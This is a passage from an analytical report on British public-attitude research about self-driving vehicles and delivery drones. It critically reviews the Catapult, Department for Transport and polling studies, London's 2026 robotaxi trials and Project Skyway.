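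Most participants were generally positive about the technology but doubted that its benefits would materialise. When their questions were answered, they asked harder ones. They wanted to know whether the vehicles would be safe and available to everyone, who would be in control, and how self-driving and ordinary cars would share the roads during the transition. After riding in a pod at ten miles an hour, or in a car with a safety driver, some thought the technology was further off than they had before, because they could see how limited it still was.

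In its 2015 study, the Catapult had expected the greatest benefits to come from shared vehicles. Participants understood this argument but were often reluctant to share, and McCool reports that savings generally did not persuade them unless a journey became at least 25–50% cheaper. Participants also feared that companies would design vehicles for the biggest markets rather than for the people with the greatest needs. This was in effect an objection to one of the main uses of the Catapult's research, because the study's traveller segments were a tool for finding markets.

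The dialogue produced little evidence that age, gender or social background affected people's reactions, whereas the Catapult had found large differences between segments. Both findings may be right, since surveys record first reactions and discussion may bring people's views closer together. A group of 150 is also too small to show moderate differences between, for example, older and younger people.

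### The Great Self-Driving Exploration

The second study was larger and better suited to measuring the effect of a ride. For the Department for Transport's *The Great Self-Driving Exploration* (2023), Thinks Insight & Strategy worked with University College London and Aurrigo, which supplied the vehicles. In 2022 they held trials in Alnwick, Manchester and Taunton, places with little previous exposure to the technology, and compared groups with different amounts of contact:

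- **High exposure:** 241 people who attended workshops over three weeks and rode in a shuttle and a pod. They answered surveys before and after, and again six months later.
- **Medium exposure:** members of the public who turned up for a ride. Researchers received 450 responses before the rides and 352 after.
- **Low exposure:** 750 local residents in each of two polls, one before the trials and one after, who neither rode nor attended workshops.
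- **National comparison:** 4,027 people elsewhere.

After their rides, the medium-exposure group was significantly more comfortable with using self-driving vehicles and with sharing the road with them, which is a measure of tolerance. In the high-exposure group, women were less comfortable than men before the trial and about as comfortable after it. The Department for Transport concluded that the trial increased comfort in the high-exposure group more than information alone did.

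The medium-exposure result calls for some caution because 98 fewer people answered the second survey, and disappointed passengers are probably the least likely to answer a second survey. As an extreme example, suppose that 270 of the original 450 people, or 60%, were comfortable from the start, nobody changed their mind, and only uncomfortable people skipped the second survey. The comfortable share would still rise to 270 ÷ 352, or 77%. Comparing only people who answered both surveys would remove this problem.

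In the workshops, the share of participants who said they knew "a fair amount" about self-driving vehicles rose from 11% to 68%. Most people who had been unsure became positive, while those who already had an opinion, favourable or not, tended to keep it. Participants consistently preferred shared and public transport to private self-driving cars. Unexpected emergency stops and software glitches during rides sometimes hardened negative views. A few sceptics took the safety operator's presence as proof that the technology was not ready.

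The choice of information also affected participants' views. An expert's video on the high proportion of collisions in which human error plays a part impressed them most, and afterwards they broadly took it for granted that self-driving vehicles could make roads safer. Fulton had used the same argument in 2017. But the statistic does not show how many of those collisions a computer would avoid, or how many new ones it would cause. Andy Graham, a transport consultant, had told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that driver-assistance features in ordinary cars might prevent many of those collisions before self-driving vehicles could. One of the study's aims was to gather evidence for "behavioural change interventions" that would help the public accept the technology, so the department, like the Catapult, was partly looking for ways to persuade people.

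### The position in late 2026

Britain gained a legal route to driverless taxis on 15 May 2026, when Part 5 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 came into force together with a permit scheme for passenger services. Companies have barely begun to use it. According to Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the permit process by early September. The government's safety principles, which will guide vehicle approval, were also still in draft that month (ITS UK, *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles*, 2026).

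Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September under the older rules for private hire cars, which require a licensed driver at the wheel. Transport for London approved up to 15 cars for a one-year supervised trial, according to *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (Nordqvist, 2026).

A company will need a government permit to operate without a driver, and the government cannot issue one for London without TfL's consent. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) called for TfL to take over the permits altogether. The committee doubted that safety results from American cities would hold on London's streets. It also noted that the cars on trial could not take wheelchairs, which is similar to what participants in the 2019 dialogue had feared. Because TfL answers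 to an elected mayor, the consent rule gives some influence to Londoners who will never use driverless taxis but will have to share the road with them.

In June 2026, 42% of Londoners opposed driverless taxis, 13 points more than supported them, according to the GLA. When asked for up to three main concerns, 48% chose the vehicles' ability to deal with unexpected situations, 41% the risk of collisions and 25% job losses. Jobs may matter more nationally. *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026) reported in November that British people feared job losses most. In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, Britons were the most wary of the eight nationalities, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars.

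YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology* reports that most Londoners would be comfortable on a self-driving train or Tube, especially with a member of staff on board. Most are uncomfortable with self-driving cars, but they tend to believe that such cars will one day be as safe as those with human drivers, according to YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?*

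In a YouGov poll of 1,000 British adults, 85% said they would choose a taxi with a human driver over a driverless one if price and convenience were the same. Uber's trial of self-driving Wayve cars could show how far such answers predict behaviour. Uber charges nothing extra for a Wayve car, and it could measure how many customers matched with one switch to an ordinary car before it arrives. However, the Wayve cars in the trial have a driver at the wheel, which will make customers less likely to switch.

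## What the drone studies found and how they were used

Connected Places Catapult has studied attitudes to drones twice, in a 2021 research programme and in its engagement work for Project Skyway, a corridor for drones flying beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). In the 2021 research, people knew little about drones, were fairly neutral about them and liked most of the proposed uses. The Catapult turned these findings into advice for businesses on how to win public support. More recent surveys also show wide support, especially for emergency uses. However, academic critics argue that research designed to increase acceptance assumes that drones should be introduced.

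### Research on how to talk about drones

According to Connected Places Catapult, the programme with Trinity McQueen, which TransportXtra reported as a £160,000 study, had three parts. The researchers set out to find out what people knew about drones and what stopped them from viewing drones more positively, then to find ways to improve public understanding, and finally to produce guidance on what to tell the public, how and where.

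The researchers tested eight use cases: law enforcement and security, keeping people safe, carrying medical supplies, monitoring traffic, construction and infrastructure, farming and mining, filming for leisure, and commercial parcel delivery. People reacted positively to most of these, particularly where they could see a clear benefit to themselves.

"Most" of the eight uses could mean five or seven, and the Catapult's public summaries do not rank them. The summaries also omit the number of participants, how researchers recruited them, what information they received and the percentage in favour of each use. By contrast, Ipsos stated how many people took part in its 2022 dialogue on drones and air taxis. Parcel delivery was probably one of the less popular uses, since the Catapult later singled it out as a use whose wider benefit was hard to see.

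The Catapult described the public as "fairly neutral" and more curious than afraid. That could mean that few people had strong views, or that similar numbers were for and against. BT's *Perceptions of drone technology* (2023) suggests some of both. The research firm Yonder surveyed 2,092 UK adults online for BT and found the public largely undecided, with similar proportions excited and anxious.

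### Ten pieces of advice

Connected Places Catapult's *Drones for Good* (2022) is a short guide for businesses that use drones or plan to. Each of its ten points pairs a finding with a recommendation.

| Finding or premise | Advice to businesses |
|---|---|
| People are curious and fairly neutral | Treat this as an "open door" to inform them |
| They have heard of drones but know little | Fill the gap with the benefits of each use |
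| Knowledge leads to acceptance | Show people how you plan to use drones |
| Negative views are less common | Lead with benefits instead of answering criticism |
| People accept uses that help them or their families | Suggest that "people like you" already benefit |
| Safety and privacy can cause concern | Be able to show how you protect both, but don't make it the main message |
| The benefits of some uses, such as parcel delivery, are less obvious | Mention fewer vans, less congestion and quicker delivery |
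| People care more about what drones do than how they work | Show real people in real situations |
| Human authority over drones is reassuring | Use pictures with humans in control |
| People trust aviation experts and scientists more than politicians or influencers | Choose credible spokespeople |

Some of this is ordinary courtesy, since a company that intends to fly over a village ought to explain why. Other parts are harder to defend, including the claim that negative views are less common. In 2017 and 2018, interviewers for the Department for Transport asked roughly 7,000 people in England, as an open question, what concerns they had about drones, if any. *Public acceptance of the use of drones for logistics* (Smith, Dickinson and colleagues, 2022) reports that 59% raised privacy or intrusion and only 5% had no concerns. The question prompts people to think of a worry, so the answers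 probably overstate how much drones bother them from day to day. Still, a business that expected few doubts would be badly prepared for public meetings.

The environmental benefits of delivering parcels by drone may not materialise. *Delivery Drone Dilemmas* (Marsden, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) reviewed earlier research and found that drones had brought only limited reductions in emissions and might create new demand for deliveries. Any advantage over vans is also shrinking as vans go electric. A particular service can still reduce emissions. One estimate is that Manna, which mostly delivers takeaways and groceries by drone, saves 150 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. But a business would need to check the figures for its own flights before advertising them.

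The advice on spokespeople may also work less well if people trust scientists because they expect them to be independent. A scientist who appears in a drone company's publicity would then be less convincing.

The guide is the clearest use of the 2021 findings, but their effect on government policy is harder to trace. Connected Places Catapult quotes Robert Courts, then transport minister, as saying the Drone Pathfinder Catalyst Programme had helped the government to "identify the potential for wider drone adoption". He was describing the whole programme, and his examples were search and rescue and climate change.

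### Does knowledge lead to support?

The guide's third point is that "knowledge and understanding drives acceptance". The Catapult's summaries report no before-and-after survey or comparison group that could show this, and even a clear change in opinion might only reflect which facts participants heard. Smith and colleagues describe an experiment with two questionnaires, one with minimal information and one that mentioned that drones are safer and cheaper. People who received the second were more positive about cargo drones, but they had been told only about the advantages.

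Smith and colleagues also reanalysed 10,615 responses to the Department for Transport's survey, in which people rated their own knowledge of drones. The figures below combine some of their categories and cover retail uses, such as parcel delivery and stock checking.

| Self-rated knowledge of drones | Support | Oppose | Neither or don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had not heard of them | 17% | 20% | 63% |
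| Hardly anything | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| A little | 36% | 34% | 31% |
| A fair amount | 42% | 32% | 26% |
| A lot | 46% | 30% | 24% |

Support rose with each level of knowledge, as the Catapult would expect. But opposition was lowest among people who had never heard of drones, and 16 points higher among those who knew hardly anything about them. If knowledge caused these differences, a leaflet that moved residents from the first group to the second would create more opponents than supporters. We can't tell from the survey whether it did. As with the Milton Keynes pods, people who were keen from the start may have chosen to learn more. Opposition also jumped only for retail uses, and varied little with knowledge for the other five uses in the survey, such as police work and emergency response.

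An earlier public dialogue gives the Catapult better support. The research company TNS BMRB ran it for the Department for Transport, the Ministry of Defence and Sciencewise, holding three waves of workshops in five places. Participants questioned experts and examined drones up close. According to Smith and colleagues, the participants became more positive and took a more balanced view of the benefits and risks, but remained concerned about safety. A German study, however, found that people were more concerned about noise once they had heard a drone.

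### Project Skyway

Skyway gave the Catapult a more definite example to discuss with the public: drones flying along a known route. Altitude Angel's *What is Skyway?* describes 165 miles of "drone superhighways" through the south of the UK. Altitude Angel, a drone traffic company, led the project from July 2022 to January 2025 with partners including BT. The operator of a beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) flight cannot see other aircraft, so they have to be detected another way. Skyway used radio sensors and cameras on towers along the route, combining their data to guide each drone away from other traffic. The drones therefore did not have to carry their own detection equipment, which would have reduced their range or payload. Trial flights began in July 2023, at first with a trained supervisor watching all of them from a command centre.

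According to Altitude Angel, the Catapult led the work on regulation and policy and had a central role in engaging the public. It consulted industry stakeholders and members of the public. Its *Project Skyway Stakeholder Engagement Report* records that they thought the corridor would make useful drone services possible, promote British innovation and perhaps make drone flights safer and more sustainable. They were concerned about the corridor's resilience and about the first and last mile of each flight.

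Both concerns are well founded. A failure in a shared ground network could affect every drone that depends on it, whereas a fault in a drone's own sensors endangers one flight. In the first and last mile, between the corridor and the places where drones take off and land, drones are lower and closer to people and may be out of range of the corridor's sensors.

It is less clear whose concerns these were. ARPAS-UK's *Project Skyway Stakeholder Engagement Report* (2024), a summary by the drone trade association, attributes worries about resilience, regulation and operational complexity to industry. Neither this summary nor the Catapult's own gives the number of residents consulted or separates their views from those of companies hoping to use the corridor. Neither mentions noise or privacy.

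Critics of Skyway had raised both. sUAS News' *Project Skyway* (2024), a defence of the scheme, replied that a fixed-wing drone cruising at 400 feet and 50mph is "virtually silent". It added that the five-mile-wide corridor would let operators plan regular routes so that no two drones crossed the same house on the same day. Being able to do this does not commit operators to doing it, and it would become harder as traffic grew. The argument also applies only to drones at cruising height. The article placed take-off and landing sites away from urban areas, which would reassure people in towns more than people in the countryside.

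Aerospace Testing International reported that the £8.5 million project ended without a successor. Altitude Angel then ran into financial trouble, and administrators took over on 7 October 2025 (The Gazette, *Appointment of Administrators*, 2025). In January the Madrid-based technology company Indra Group (2026) announced a deal to buy the assets of GuardianUTM, Altitude Angel's drone traffic platform. The corridor's sensor system, ARROW, was a separate product.

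Aerospace Testing International blamed Skyway's end on a commercial drone market that was still failing to grow significantly, and public opposition does not seem to have been the cause. Even with residents' support, the corridor would have needed paying customers. The project was funded through the Future Flight Challenge, a £300 million programme that combined £125 million of public money with at least £175 million from industry. sUAS News' *Britain's Future Flight revolution stalled by red tape, funding droughts* (2026) reports that an official evaluation of the programme found regulatory delays, funding shortages and a lack of commercial focus. The article's headline also mentions public scepticism.

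### The objection to aiming for acceptance

Like the Catapult, an industry consortium studied acceptance in order to increase it. Project XCelerate's *The Future of Flight* presents the consortium's research from the same year on public acceptance of drones and how to "best support it".

Smith and colleagues object to this approach. Nobody has yet settled how many delivery drones will fly, where or how often, so people who accept them cannot know what they are accepting. Consultation may then amount to "rubber stamping" a decision others have already made. They also note that the European Union's aviation safety agency suggested starting with the most socially beneficial uses, such as medical deliveries, to get round public resistance. People who welcome drones carrying blood samples may later find that drones also carry takeaways on the same route. The Catapult's advice to use pictures of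 the most popular use cases carries a similar risk if a company mainly delivers parcels.

Marsden and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the earlier paper, warn against presuming that drones are inevitable and that the only question is how to get people to accept them. They used Q-Sort, a method in which people rank statements by how much they agree with them and researchers group people with similar rankings. After a first round with 53 professionals, they had YouGov recruit 610 residents of Coventry, the Bournemouth area and parts of Cornwall. In all three places the largest group was the "Drone Sceptics", who worried about privacy, terrorism and wildlife. The sceptics in Coventry also strongly agreed that taxes should not pay for drone trials. Britain used taxes to finance much of the work on Skyway. Among the professionals, the keenest advocates of drones worked in the industry or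 were promoting local trials.

Marsden and colleagues write that the "vast majority" of residents were sceptics, but by their own figures the share was 43% (262 of 610), or 64% if the 202 people who did not fit any group are left out. The rankings are also relative, since someone who agrees with all 25 statements still has to put some of them at the bottom. The 43% therefore does not measure how many people oppose delivery drones. It does show that the privacy worries that the Catapult told businesses to keep in the background are central to many people's view of the subject.

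The Catapult has a reasonable answer to part of this criticism. Its stated aims in 2021 included correcting misperceptions and explaining benefits, and some fears about drones are mistaken. Many people know drones mainly as hobbyists' machines that hover and take pictures, whereas a delivery drone is more likely to fly straight past. Correcting a false belief helps people make up their own minds. But the Catapult wrote of allaying "misperceptions / concerns", as if the two were the same. Someone who thinks a delivery drone is filming the garden may be wrong, but objecting to its noise is not a misperception.

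The Catapult went further with Skyway, concluding that a successful corridor would have to consider the needs of nearby residents as well as businesses. ARPAS-UK lists the Catapult's recommendations as transparent communication, independent regulation and comprehensive risk mitigation. The last two would change how the corridor operates as well as how companies describe it. But the recommendations came late. ARPAS-UK published its summary in August 2024, a year after the first trial flights and five months before the project ended, although the Catapult must have spoken to people earlier. Consultation is more than a formality if objections can change the plan, and neither summary mentions a change to the route or the flights as a result.

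### British attitudes since 2024

Recent polls are more favourable to drones than the Catapult's "fairly neutral" finding, though the organisations behind them also have an interest in drones. NATS, the air traffic service, pays Ipsos to survey the public each year. NATS's *Public support for drones in the UK reaches new heights* (2025) reports that 86% of people supported using drones in emergencies, 81% for inspecting infrastructure and 58% for deliveries. The first two figures had each risen by ten points in a year. In an earlier year, Ipsos questioned 1,228 members of its online panel, according to NATS's *Majority of UK public support use of drones* (2023). With a sample of that size, a ten-point rise is unlikely to be chance.

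NATS also compared its figures with one from 2021, when 29% of people thought the benefits of drones outweighed the negatives. The comparison exaggerates the change, because people can support drones in an emergency and still think drones in general do more harm than good. NATS is developing technology to fit drones into shared airspace, and it released the figures four days before a drone trade show it was sponsoring.

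A survey for the University of Birmingham used a question closer to the one from 2021. YouGov questioned 3,588 UK adults between December 2024 and January 2025. The university's *Future Flight technology could take off in UK with public support* names UK Research and Innovation as the funder, through the Future Flight Challenge. That programme also paid for Skyway, although academics ran this survey. It found that 68% thought the benefits of drones that carry no passengers outweighed the drawbacks. Compared with the 29% in 2021, this suggests that opinion has become more favourable, even allowing for differences in wording.

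Deliveries may also have gained support. In the responses that Smith and colleagues reanalysed, 34% of people supported retail uses and 32% opposed them. In 2025, NATS found that 58% were in favour of deliveries. The earlier question included stock checking and interviewers asked it in person, so the size of any increase is uncertain. The order of preference has hardly changed, with emergency uses first, inspections second and deliveries well behind.

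Much of this support is conditional. In the University of Birmingham's *Rethinking the Skies* (2026), 73% of people said that new aircraft such as drones and air taxis should come into use only if they are more sustainable than existing transport. If emissions savings are as limited as Marsden and colleagues found, many delivery services could fail to meet that condition.

Plans for an NHS drone network in Wales have met a similar response. Mansfield (2026), in *Public backing for medical drone deliveries in Wales*, reports strong support where drones could improve services or patients' outcomes, including in remote communities, but only if the benefits to patients are clear. The Catapult found the same link between benefit and support in 2021, and advised businesses to publicise the benefit. In Wales, the health service will first have to show that patients benefit, for instance that a sample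 reaches the laboratory sooner by drone than by van and that the time saved helps them.
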